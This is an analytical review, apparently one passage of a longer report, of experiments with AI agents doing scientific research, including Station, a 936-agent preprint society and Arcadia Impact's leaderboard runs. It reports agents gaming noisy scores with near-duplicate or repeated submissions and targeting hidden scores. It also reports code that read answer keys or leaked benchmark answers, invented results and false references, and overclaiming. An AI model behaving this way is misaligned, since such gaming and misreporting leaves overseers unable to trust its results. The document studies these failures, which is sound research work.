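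In the kissing-number case, the evidence of borrowing is much stronger. Three agents worked on the same pattern of 17,088 pairs within hours of its publication, and Together AI describes them building on one another's structures as they traded first place. But the discovery may not have depended on this borrowing. The decisive new structure came from one agent, and it is unclear how much that agent drew on earlier posts. The later steps used standard numerical methods, and alpha_omega_agents was itself one of the agents reducing the penalty, so it might well have finished alone. The best-supported benefit of the exchange is therefore speed.

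The jump from 593 to 604 doesn't measure that benefit either, because AlphaEvolve set its record almost a year earlier, with older models. A public contest also attracts many agents and a lot of computing power, which helps even if the agents don't communicate. The kissing number is also the arena's most impressive case. The Erdős problem had many discussion threads but a less impressive outcome.

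Researchers also build on each other's records without an arena. For their records in dimensions 49 to 55, Yang and colleagues started from a published set of 7,069 compatible lines, each a pair of opposite lattice points, and enlarged it to 7,077. Less than six weeks later, Kamenetsky had enlarged the set to 7,193 and improved all seven bounds, along with six others. They shared their work through papers and public code, with no common leaderboard. Here, as in the arena, a stranger can check a result exactly and then extend it, though a forum may shorten the wait from weeks to hours.

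Measuring the arena's effect would require comparing agents with and without communication, as Park and colleagues did. For the kissing number, one could give the arrangement of 8 April to several isolated agents and count how many remove the last overlaps. To test the more important step, the agents would have to start from what was public the day before. Both tests would need models trained before April 2026, since the solution may be in the training data of newer ones.

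## Research without a score: Station

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of agents five problems without a score, such as explaining how a neural network plans ahead. EinsteinArena's agents could compute how far an arrangement of spheres was from a valid one, but these agents had no comparable measure of progress. They worked in Station, a simulated research community that researchers had previously tested only on scored problems.

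For three of the problems, Du and Chung compared the results with a published paper for each. Station's agents rediscovered 62.7% of the papers' main findings on average, while two other systems rediscovered between 14% and 21%. The gap is large, but it is hard to say what caused it or how much we can infer about new research from rediscovery.

### Rooms, ticks and an internal literature

A Station run starts with six agents. Three use Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two use Claude Opus 4.8 and one uses GPT-5.5. Each chooses its own research direction. Time is divided into ticks. In each tick, every agent receives one message from Station and gives one response, which can contain several actions. A run lasts 300 ticks, without internet access or human intervention.

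Station consists of rooms, and an agent has to enter a room to use its functions. In the Research Center, agents read the task and order experiments. An agent describes the experiment in plain language, and a coding assistant, OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-5.5, writes the program, runs it and reports back. On these problems the Research Center has no evaluator, so the report contains measurements but no overall score.

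Agents publish their findings as papers in the Archive Room. A reviewer agent judges each submission by guidelines modelled on those for workshops at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Only accepted papers stay in the archive for others to read and cite. Agents can post half-finished ideas without review in a forum called the Public Memory Room. They can also exchange private mail or meet in a chat room.

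No ordinary agent stays for a whole run. Each must leave within 150 ticks, and Station replaces it with a new agent on the same model. The new agent can take over an earlier agent's name and private notes. For its first 20 ticks, it cannot access the archive, the forum or the other agents, so it can form its own ideas before reading everyone else's.

After the last tick, a separate Codex agent, which can't run new experiments, reads the records and combines the findings into a report of about 8,000 words. Du and Chung grade this report, not the individual papers.

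### Keeping agents on hard questions

Without a score, an agent can pick an easy question and then argue that it was important. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. They added two mechanisms to Station to counter it.

The first is a Supervisor. When the GPT-5.5 agent publishes its first paper, Station gives it this role and bars it from running experiments or publishing, which leaves five agents doing research. Each of them must send the Supervisor a proposal in which it explains why a human researcher would care about its question and promises to work on it for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor then checks on most agents by mail every ten ticks. It refuses to let an agent switch early because of bugs or negative results unless the work has become impossible. Agents choose their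 own topics, and the Supervisor may not suggest any.

The other mechanism is Meta Reflection, in which an agent must stop every 50 ticks and review its own work as if it were an outside human expert. The review lasts three turns, during which Station replaces the agent's usual model with GPT-5.5, which Du and Chung had found to be more rigorous and neutral about the value of research. Station picks one of eleven prompts at random. In one, the reviewer considers whether the agent dismissed a whole class of methods after a single run. In another, the reviewer considers whether the agent switches direction too readily or has been stuck on a futile approach.

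In one case, an agent had worked out how a game-playing network tracks walls and corridors, which had little to do with the assigned question of how the network plans. After Meta Reflection identified this problem, the agent applied its analysis to the movable boxes instead, whose positions affect the plan.

### Three papers with their findings withheld

Du and Chung took the three problems from papers chosen for oral presentation at ICLR in 2025 and 2026. The agents received each paper's main question and the materials to investigate it, but not its findings. Before the runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 sub-discoveries.

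The planning problem concerns a network trained by trial and error to push boxes onto targets. Four sub-discoveries are about probing, which means training a simple classifier to predict something from the network's internal state, here what will happen several moves later. Four describe how the network builds and revises its plans. The last three are about intervention. If a researcher changes the internal state along the direction the probe found, the network should switch from a short route to a longer one.

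The second problem concerns a table of a language model's outputs, with a row for each opening text and a column for each possible continuation. The table is low-rank if a few basic patterns can reconstruct nearly all of it. The paper reports that the table is low-rank and that the relations between its rows carry over to new columns, so one can predict the model's output for one text by combining its outputs for others.

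The third problem concerns recurrent networks, which read inputs one at a time and keep a running internal state. The networks have to recall an input after a fixed delay, and the question is how they store it and when they forget it.

Du and Chung ran each problem three times, produced three reports per run, and had a GPT-5.5 grader mark each report three times. A sub-discovery counted only if the report stated it and gave evidence for it. The table shows the average share of sub-discoveries recovered. Codex Multiagent-v2 is an OpenAI system in which one agent delegates work to others, and AI Scientist-v2 is the successor to Sakana AI's original system.

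| System | Planning | Low-rank outputs | Recurrent networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station, 300 ticks | 75.8% | 70.4% | 41.9% | 62.7% |
| Station, first 100 ticks | 72.4% | 70.4% | 40.7% | 61.2% |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 6.1% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 15.4% |
| AI Scientist-v2 with Gemini | 18.2% | 32.4% | 11.1% | 20.6% |
| AI Scientist-v2 with Claude | 19.2% | 32.4% | 0.0% | 17.2% |
| AI Scientist-v2 with GPT | 6.1% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 14.4% |

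Station's worst full run on each problem beat every run of the other systems, so its lead is unlikely to be luck. The grader also seems reliable, at least on the planning problem. An author of the planning paper marked six reports without knowing which system had produced them, and agreed with the grader on 64 of 66 judgements. Agreement was easier because most of the sub-discoveries were plainly missing from the four reports by other systems. But even if both disagreements were about Station's two reports, the expert and the grader would still have agreed on 20 of the 22 judgements about those reports. Nobody made this check for the other two problems.

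The percentages probably exaggerate the difference in ability, though, because the sub-discoveries depend on one another. An agent that probes for the wrong thing at the start of the planning problem is very unlikely to find the right way to intervene later. Du and Chung say this happened to the other systems, which may have lost most of the points because of one bad early choice.

### What the agents missed

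Station's agents did best on the opening steps. They recovered 99% of the probing findings but only about 60% of the intervention findings. They also missed the planning paper's discovery that the network plans both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. On the low-rank problem, they found every sub-discovery about the basic structure but only 18.5% of those about its use in prediction.

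Station's agents had the most trouble with the recurrent networks. The paper explains why some networks forget old inputs abruptly, and Station recovered only 7.4% of the findings on that point. Its agents had often tried to improve the networks' memory instead of explaining the forgetting. Memory performance can be measured, so the agents had something to optimize even though the problem was unscored. The Supervisor would not have stopped them, because improving memory was a legitimate direction and they stuck to it.

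### What explains the gap?

Du and Chung gave the systems comparable amounts of time for running experiments but did not match the number of tokens. Codex Multiagent-v2 wrote at most about half as many tokens as Station. But after 100 ticks, Station had already recovered 61.2%, with about as many tokens written as Codex Multiagent-v2 in a full run and less experiment time. AI Scientist-v2 usually wrote more than Station. With Claude, it wrote at least 43 million tokens per run on the recurrent networks, compared with at most 7.7 million for Station, and recovered nothing. A larger budget therefore doesn't look like the main explanation for Station's results, although these counts cover only output and Station's agents also read a great deal.

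The mixture of models is harder to rule out. Station combined three model families, while each of the other systems used one per run. Models with different training may propose different ideas and notice different mistakes, which could reduce idea collapse. Du and Chung acknowledge that the systems differed in both models and workflow, and they don't credit decentralisation in particular. They have not run Station with six copies of GPT-5.5, which would separate the effect of the models from that of the workflow.

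The instructions for the final report differed too. Station's report writer had to tell one coherent story, could leave out negative results, and had to present the strongest findings "confidently without unnecessary hedging". Codex Multiagent-v2 had to include failed approaches, audit findings and its "strongest scoped scientific claim" in a report of similar length. A grader that counts distinct findings will tend to favour a report like Station's. Having the same agent write up every system's records would remove this difference, but it probably wouldn't close the gap, since the other systems, judging by their records, went wrong long before the report was written.

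To test the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, Du and Chung removed both and ran the planning problem three more times. Recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and dropped markedly for the intervention findings, which have to build on earlier results. This is the best evidence that the mechanisms help, though Station kept about two thirds of its lead over the best other system on this problem without them. Because Du and Chung removed them together, on one problem, we can't tell whether both are useful.

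The evidence on how the mechanisms work is weaker. The average project lasted 67.0 ticks with them and 55.5 without, but a rule that commits agents to a direction for 60 ticks will lengthen projects whether or not the extra time is useful. Du and Chung report that 71.7% of reflections led to experiments that deepened or checked the agent's current work. They give no comparable figure for other periods, and since the Supervisor blocked most changes of direction, many of these agents would have continued that work without reflecting.

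The results after 100 ticks don't fit the persistence explanation very well either. By then, an agent could have completed at most one 60-tick commitment. The remaining 200 ticks left time for several more commitments and reflections, yet average recovery rose by only 1.5 points, which is within the noise. Perhaps an 8,000-word report has no room for later findings, or perhaps the agents had run out of ideas they could develop. Agora's agents also made nearly all their progress early, although they had a score to guide them.

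### Does rediscovery measure discovery?

Choosing a good question is a large part of research, and here the human authors had already chosen the questions. Some questions also contain part of the answer. For the low-rank problem, Du and Chung asked whether a model's outputs have a low-rank structure that supports prediction. All the systems recovered at least 86% of the findings about the basic structure, which is not surprising because the question included that structure.

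The agents may also have seen some of the answers in training. The planning paper appeared in April 2025, and the models' training data ends between January 2025 and January 2026. Du and Chung reply that the models could not produce most of the findings when asked directly, and that the other systems used the same models and did badly. That is a good argument that memory doesn't explain Station's lead, but a vague memory of the paper might still have raised the 75.8% score by helping an agent choose the right thing to probe. Chung also co-wrote the planning paper, so one of Station's designers knew the answers to the problem on which it scored highest.

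A rediscovery test can also underrate a system, because it gives no credit for important findings that aren't in the paper. To check this, Du and Chung asked an author of the planning paper to rate 24 research proposals from Station that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5 and thought they focused too much on minor details. The author may have preferred questions like those in the paper, but the ratings don't suggest that the test overlooked many important discoveries.

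### Two problems without a reference paper

Du and Chung also gave Station two problems with no paper to rediscover. They ran Station once on each, picked out the findings that looked interesting and tested them further. This can show that the agents are capable of finding something new, but not how often they do.

One problem the agents studied was subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait, such as a liking for cats, to another model through training data that seems unrelated, such as lists of numbers. The agents trained the second model with LoRA, which saves compute by training only small matrices added to the model. The transfer first grew and then shrank as they made the matrices larger. Human researchers reported the same pattern in a paper published after the agents' training data cutoff.

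The agents also found that training only the early layers restored the transfer. Du and Chung confirmed this with five animals. For example, the second model named the eagle as its favourite in 2.8% of answers with large matrices in every layer, and in 64.8% when they trained only the early layers. As far as Du and Chung know, this finding is new.

However, Du and Chung cite later work by Lawrence Feng, who found that the rise and fall disappears with enough data and a learning rate tuned for each matrix size. Both the agents and the human researchers apparently observed an effect of their training settings, so agreement with human work doesn't guarantee that a finding is sound or general. Training only the early layers may partly make up for a badly chosen learning rate.

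The other problem was why models that answer questions about images describe things that aren't there. The agents halved the output of one component in the last two layers while the model read its prompt, and the number of correct answers rose from 28 to 35 out of 40. When Du and Chung tried this on 1,000 new examples, the same model improved only from 88.4% to 89.2%. The change removed seven of the twelve errors on the small set but only about 7% of those on the large one. Three other models gained between 1.2 and 12.7 points, so the method seems to work, though the agents' own test greatly overstated how much it helped the first model.

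### Two papers that the experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test, called a shadow evaluation. The researchers behind two unpublished NeurIPS submissions wrote down their research question, which was given to an AI agent. The same researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Their own findings were not yet public, so the agent could not look them up or remember them from training.

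One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that, without access to the correct answers, warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with full internet access, $3,000 of model usage and additional money for GPUs. A single agent led the work and could create subagents to help.

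The personality paper received 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem themselves. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking.

The problems were in the research itself. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets and dropped them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offer no advantage for such a detector. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap", because a few failed attempts can't show that nothing would work. Both agents finished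 with more than half their model budget unspent.

The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never accepted one and raised many of the objections that the experts later made. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents reacted by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. The agents also gave too much weight to a more lenient reviewing tool that had recommended acceptance. It is unclear how good the stricter reviewer was, since it might have rejected strong papers too.

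Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. The core team openly doubts that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they would like people who disagree with them to join future evaluations. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, mentions experts who think that a stricter scaffold would fix some of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. That agent used more realistic data but also failed to make a new contribution, and spent its whole model budget in just over two days.

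These results conflict with Station's less than they first seem to. A single lead agent with helpers resembles Codex Multiagent-v2, which also did badly in Du and Chung's test. Station earned credit for each finding it could support, whereas the two papers had to make a convincing contribution as a whole. Nobody has asked experts whether they would accept one of Station's reports, so a shadow evaluation of Station is the obvious next test.

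Station's Supervisor would at least have stopped the detector agent from abandoning six approaches in 14 hours. But both agents then spent days polishing papers that their own reviewer kept rejecting, and a rule against changing direction could make this worse. An agent has to recognise whether a failure calls for a better experiment or a new idea, and the fixed 60-tick commitment is the same in both cases.

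A score doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique that improves a model as much as a technique from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The agents could measure their progress and used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain.

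## 936 agents with a preprint server and a journal

Station's agents wrote papers for one another, and a single reviewer agent decided what entered the archive. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues tried a much larger version of this in *A Society of AI Scientists*, which appeared on 19 November 2026. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories posted 936 studies to a shared preprint server, criticised one another's work and founded a journal. Schmidgall had already connected three laboratories in a similar way in AgentRxiv.

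The agents were fairly good at finding errors when they examined the code behind a paper, but much worse when they had only the text. They were better at testing ideas than at coming up with new ones, though the comparisons with human research need careful reading.

### From one laboratory to 35

The experiment ran from 19 August to 12 November, according to *刚刚，alphaXiv甩出AI Agent专属预印本服务器* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how it began with one laboratory and grew to five, then 35. Each laboratory had its own human operators, models and hardware. Some agents ran on laptops without a GPU, others on clusters of NVIDIA B200 chips. About two thirds used Claude models.

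The operators supplied the computing power, set the budgets and chose the general topics. The agents came up with hypotheses, designed the experiments and analysed the data. The operators were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers, but this rule is hard to enforce across 35 laboratories.

In most of the studies, the agents trained or examined openly available language models with at most 14 billion parameters, but some studies were about subjects as distant as solar physics. The agents were therefore more like a research community than a team working on one problem. They exchanged about 9,500 messages, roughly ten per agent, in 229 chat rooms they had set up themselves.

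Fewer than 936 agents were probably at work at any one time. There were exactly as many agents as studies, which suggests that the researchers counted a new agent for each study. If so, an average of 78 agents would have started a study each week.

Some good habits emerged early. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections, often within hours of announcing a result. Once negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often. Across all laboratories, only 22.6% of the studies reported that the evidence supported their main hypothesis. The agents evidently had little incentive to present a failure as a success, though the low figure could also mean that many of their hypotheses were poor.

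### What the number ledger guarantees

Every study came with runnable code, raw data and a ledger that links the numbers in the paper to the output files they came from. The ledgers cover 1.92 million numbers, or about 2,000 per study. A reader who doubts a reported accuracy can check it in the output file. In AgentRxiv, Schmidgall and Moor had to do such checks by hand.

Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues checked 23,811 numbers that they could match to a field in the raw data. 机器之心 reports that 93.8% agreed exactly with the stored output. Most of the others differed because of rounding, scaling or sign, and the researchers found no invented numbers among them.

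That is a good result, but this check was unlikely to catch an invented number. A number that an agent made up may not correspond to any field in the raw data, in which case it would not have been among the 23,811. The sample is also only about 1% the size of the full ledger.

A number can also match its file and still mislead. If a program tests a model on questions from the model's training data, the output file will contain a high accuracy and the ledger will link to it correctly. The code may implement a different method from the one in the paper. Or the number may be real but come from a different experiment than the one the paper names, an error that *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines in papers by research agents.

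Agents also recomputed headline findings from the saved output files and reproduced every one they tested. This check is weaker than rerunning the experiment, which is what Agora's agents did, because any mistake made while producing the files stays in them.

### Referees who read only the text

In the last week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with an agent as editor and language models as referees. Model costs for the journal's 1,408 reviews came to $52.65, or less than four cents each.

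In a test of such reviews, the referees read two versions of each of 16 papers, a draft with a flawed experiment and a corrected version that disclosed the limitation. Referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of the 16 drafts, but they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

An editor who rejected every manuscript that drew the objection would reject 11 flawed drafts and 10 corrected papers. Flawed drafts would make up about 52% of the rejections, hardly more than their 50% share of all 32 manuscripts. The journal's editor concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

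The missing code can't fully explain the repeated objections, because the disclosure was in the text, where a careful reader could have noticed it. Some of the objections may have been fair, since admitting a weakness doesn't remove it. But an editor learns little from an objection that stays the same whether or not the author has addressed it.

Another test casts doubt on text-only judges in general. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues tested 21 configurations, and according to Maier every one failed a simple check that used text with its words scrambled. Scrambled text has no argument to assess, so a judge that fails this check is probably responding to something other than the argument.

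Adding more referees may not help much if they run on similar models, because they tend to miss the same things. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes MoltJournal, another preprint server for agents, which draws each review panel from different model families where possible to reduce this problem. Torres also summarises Shawn Shen's account of taking part in a protein design competition with a team of agents. A separate reviewer agent helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions.

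### Three submissions in the queue

During the journal's only week, its account ran out of credit and the referee panel stopped. The editor used the pause to read the code of three submissions waiting for review. Within 15 minutes, it had found a serious gap between the paper's claims and its code in all three.

In the first, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In the second, the prompt already contained the functions the model was supposed to discover. In the third, a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. A ledger would not have revealed any of these faults, because the reported numbers could still match the output files.

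The editor posted a warning about one paper in the shared chat, which led another agent to check its own submission. Within a hundred seconds, that agent had found that benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment and had withdrawn the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Three papers are a small sample, but the editor apparently read them because they were next in line, not because they looked suspicious. If only a third of submissions had such a fault, the chance that three random submissions would all have one would be about 4%. Such faults were therefore probably common among the journal's submissions.

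Chen and colleagues compared the code with the paper before the experiment. This is better than comparing them afterwards, because an agent can fix the code before it uses computing time on a meaningless run.

### Turning objections into scripts

Reading code can show that an experiment has a fault, but not always whether the fault matters. A guest editor of the journal therefore turned 276 criticisms of 43 papers into scripts and ran them on the data that came with the papers. For instance, if a referee suspected that a result depended on a few unusual examples, a script could remove them and repeat the analysis.

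The referees had labelled 156 of the criticisms major, and 77 of those (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion. They had labelled the other 120 minor, and 24 of those (20%) also overturned it.

A major criticism was about two and a half times as likely to be fatal as a minor one, so the referees' labels were informative, but they were still a poor basis for a decision. An editor who rejected papers for major criticisms and ignored minor ones would often have acted on an objection that changed nothing, and would have overlooked 24 minor ones that did change something.

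The text-only referees also look more useful in these results than in the test with the 16 drafts. They cost little to run and raise many objections, a good share of which prove decisive, but they can't identify which ones. It makes sense to treat their reviews as a list of things to check, and to use the scripts to settle as many as possible.

Scripts can only settle objections that can be tested with the existing data. If a study lacks a control experiment, somebody has to run it. The percentages are of criticisms, not papers, so one badly flawed paper could account for several of the 101 fatal objections. Turning a referee's sentence into a calculation also takes some judgement, and a script that applies an unreasonable test could overturn a sound conclusion.

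### The same contrast in 117 papers

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with agents that worked alone. Three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer that reads only the manuscript, graded them on the ICLR conference's ten-point scale. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and results. Two of the human researchers also compared each paper with its files.

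| Agent | Score from text only | Score with code and logs | Papers that contradict their own files | Papers with false references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

A reviewer that saw only the text rated Claude Code's papers as highly as the average human submission to ICLR 2025, which scored 5.42. This is weak evidence of the quality of Claude Code's papers, because the reviewer could barely distinguish good human papers from bad ones. It scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, whereas the human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points higher. By the researchers' reading of its reviews, it would also have accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected.

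With the code and logs available, all three scores fell, and Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. Codex's papers were less ambitious, and many were small pilot studies, but nearly all matched their files. Kimi Code's papers often contained invented results or comparisons with methods it had never run.

The reviewers changed along with the access to the code, so the fall in the scores doesn't isolate the effect of that access. The three agents may be harsher than the Stanford reviewer. The human check doesn't have this problem, and it found contradictions that nobody could have found by reading the manuscript alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference, mostly because the experiments were too weak.

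Different papers also scored well under the two kinds of review. Kimi Code's papers on topics that need a GPU, such as computer vision, scored 0.20 points higher than its other papers when the reviewer saw only the text, but 0.50 points lower when reviewers could inspect the files. In these well-established fields, an agent can easily write something that looks like a normal paper, but the experiments are harder to run correctly.

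The problem persists with newer models. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote follow-up studies to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. GPT-6 Astra graded the submissions, including the working files. *Beyond fabrication* reports that only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity check, which includes whether the code matches the described method. None of the submissions by agents using Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5 passed.

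A submission fails the integrity check if it misses a single criterion. The three Claude agents met between 59% and 67% of the individual criteria, but one of the other agents passed the whole check on 11 of its 15 submissions.

### When a null result becomes a proof

A paper can still contain errors even if its numbers are right and its code does what the paper says. In the 936-agent study, 552 abstracts reported a null result, meaning no statistically significant effect, and 68% of them presented it as proof that no effect existed.

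Suppose one version of a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right and another version gets 65 out of a different 100. The difference is not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to 18 points. The second version could be slightly worse or much better, and the test was too small to tell which. Measuring the difference to within two points either way would take about 4,500 questions for each version.

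People make this mistake too, but agents may be especially prone to it if they don't plan for a null result. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) found that none of the tested models spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis when generating research ideas. A researcher who sets out to show that an effect is absent can choose a large enough sample in advance, but an agent that expected an effect usually has only its original sample when it doesn't find one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that half of the 117 papers they examined had experiments too limited for their purpose.

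The *Journal of Agent Research* flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. In one particularly bad case, agents sent too many requests, received thousands of error messages, and plotted these as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A reviewer would have noticed after looking at a few of the raw outputs.

### Are the agents' papers more rigorous than human ones?

Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues matched 202 agent papers with 202 human preprints from the same months and removed the authors' names and institutions. Two of Google's Gemini models then rated the papers on a ten-point scale. The table shows how much higher or lower the agent papers scored on average.

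| Criterion | Agent papers compared with human papers |
|---|---|
| Keeping claims in line with the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage over the human preprints came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints, but the difference was not significant. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) is therefore too general when it summarises the study as finding that agents produced more rigorous research than humans.

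The result may therefore be due more to the first laboratory's process than to agents. Other laboratories could presumably adopt that process, and so could people. Scoring well on rigour might also be easier when replicating earlier work than when trying something new.

The judges are a bigger concern. They read only the text and could not check the code or see the figures, so a paper with faults like those of the three queued submissions could have received an excellent mark for rigour. They gave the agent papers their highest marks for keeping claims in line with the evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Most of the agent papers with null results drew the wrong conclusion from them, and the agents' own journal found overclaiming in most submissions.

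One possible explanation is that model judges reward cautious language. Zhang, Wang and colleagues noticed that both of their automated reviews gave credit for honesty about negative results, which human reviewers would not count as a strength. Human papers may overclaim just as often, and comparing how humans and agents interpret null results would help settle this.

The marks for novelty are no more reliable. Evans asked scientists to judge research ideas that language models had derived from their recent preprints, and 6,749 replied. Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists. The study covered ideas rather than finished papers and did not include computer science, but there is no obvious reason why models would be much better at judging machine learning papers. Human raters would also have been biased, since the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own.

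### Diagnosis without a remedy

Novelty is easier to judge within one subject. The agents' largest line of research was continual learning, which means training a model on new material without making it forget what it learned before. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues compared the agents' 125 main studies on this subject with 166 papers that major conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026.

Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agent studies. A smaller share, 76%, proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% for the agents. The agents typically built a small test of their own, used it to diagnose a problem and stopped there. When agents and humans studied the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

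The comparison is unfair to the agents in one respect, because conferences select papers partly for novelty, while the agent studies are unfiltered. But selection can't explain the whole gap. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, which would be 40 of the 125 agent studies. Even if those 40 included every novel study, only about 63% of them would introduce something new, and about 34% would beat the strongest existing method.

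The working conditions may explain some of the rest. Many agents had modest hardware, none had more than 12 weeks, and people had chosen the agents' general topics. But introducing a new measure or problem setting doesn't take a large cluster. According to 机器之心, the agents tended to choose familiar subjects or make small improvements on existing benchmarks.

Some of their findings are interesting all the same. One experiment used the stored intermediate results that a language model keeps after reading a prompt, so that it doesn't have to process the text again. An untrained base model received these results from a version that had gone through reinforcement learning. Without any change to its own weights, the base model achieved 86% of the trained version's improvement on the MATH-500 problems. (The base model was "untrained" only in the sense that it had not had the reinforcement learning.)

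Another experiment deleted the stored results for a particular fact. On artificial lists, a small trained add-on could still recover the fact in 83% to 94% of cases from traces elsewhere in the stored results. In a third experiment, models passed on memorised facts about fictional people through training text that never mentioned those people. This resembles the subliminal learning that Station's agents studied.

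Agents also reached some results before similar ones appeared in human papers, including on how self-distillation can fail. The researchers think a few of the studies could grow into full papers. These cases show that the agents can find something new, but the continual-learning comparison gives a better idea of how often they do.

### Visible scores and an early leader

Maier reports that the agents' citation chains were no deeper than chance would predict. If the agents had been building a body of knowledge together, one would expect long chains of studies, each extending the one before. Sharing a preprint server evidently isn't enough to make agents develop one another's ideas. In Agora, most work did build on earlier work in one long line, but all the agents there were trying to improve the same score.

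A common score can discourage agents from exploring. In controlled trials, which EinsteinArena lacked, Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues found that agents crowded around an early leader when they could see one another's scores. Crowding is efficient if the leader has the best approach, but an early lead may be luck, especially if the scores are noisy.

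## When agents chase a noisy score

An agent that realises its scores are noisy can try to get a lucky score instead of finding better methods. Agents did this in two of three runs that Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, published in August 2026. In the other run, the agents got the top score almost immediately and went on to do the best research of the three.

### Pull requests, a leaderboard and check-ins

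In each run, four to six Claude agents received a task and a description of how their work would be scored. They submitted each finding, with a hypothesis and a result, as a pull request (a proposed change to a shared code repository). The scaffold scored each submission on data the agents couldn't see and posted the score on a leaderboard. Agents could read and comment on one another's pull requests. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the agents received a score for every submission, so the hidden data was not a held-out test.

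Reading hundreds of submissions is slow, so the Arcadia researchers also used check-ins. Partway through a run, they copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what its current goal was and whether it would behave differently without competition. The original agent carried on undisturbed. A judge model then rated how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted, from 0 if the agent was pursuing only the measurement to 100 if it was pursuing the intended outcome.

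### A steady rise in score

The simplest task was to teach a model bundles of made-up associations, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a bundle's missing members. The score was the model's accuracy on hidden examples, as long as the model stayed coherent. The best score rose in steady steps, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused.

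The researchers looked more closely at several points where the check-in ratings dropped. One agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a rival. Another had dismissed the public practice score as uninformative and was optimizing directly for the hidden one. A third had decided that the hidden score could no longer distinguish between its best settings, and had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row. It explained at the check-in that the leaderboard counted its highest score, so each near-duplicate was another chance at a higher one, and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

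Copying a rival is the least worrying of these, because agents share their work so that others can build on it. The near-duplicates used up experiments and made the final score less trustworthy. The Arcadia researchers don't think any of this lowered the overall quality of the run, but the person in charge had missed all of it.

### The essay lottery

The most open-ended task was to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that safety researchers pick up Claude's opinions on AI safety by talking to it. Model judges graded the post, partly through a debate. The experimenters hoped the agents would add evidence and improve the argument with each draft.

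After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents had worked out almost immediately how the judges operated and that their grades were inconsistent. One agent noted that the same text had scored 5.75 and 3.0 in the debate, a gap of nearly two thirds of the range across all drafts (3.0 to 7.33). Every agent ended up resubmitting the same text in the hope of a lucky grade, which some of Chen and colleagues' agents had also tried.

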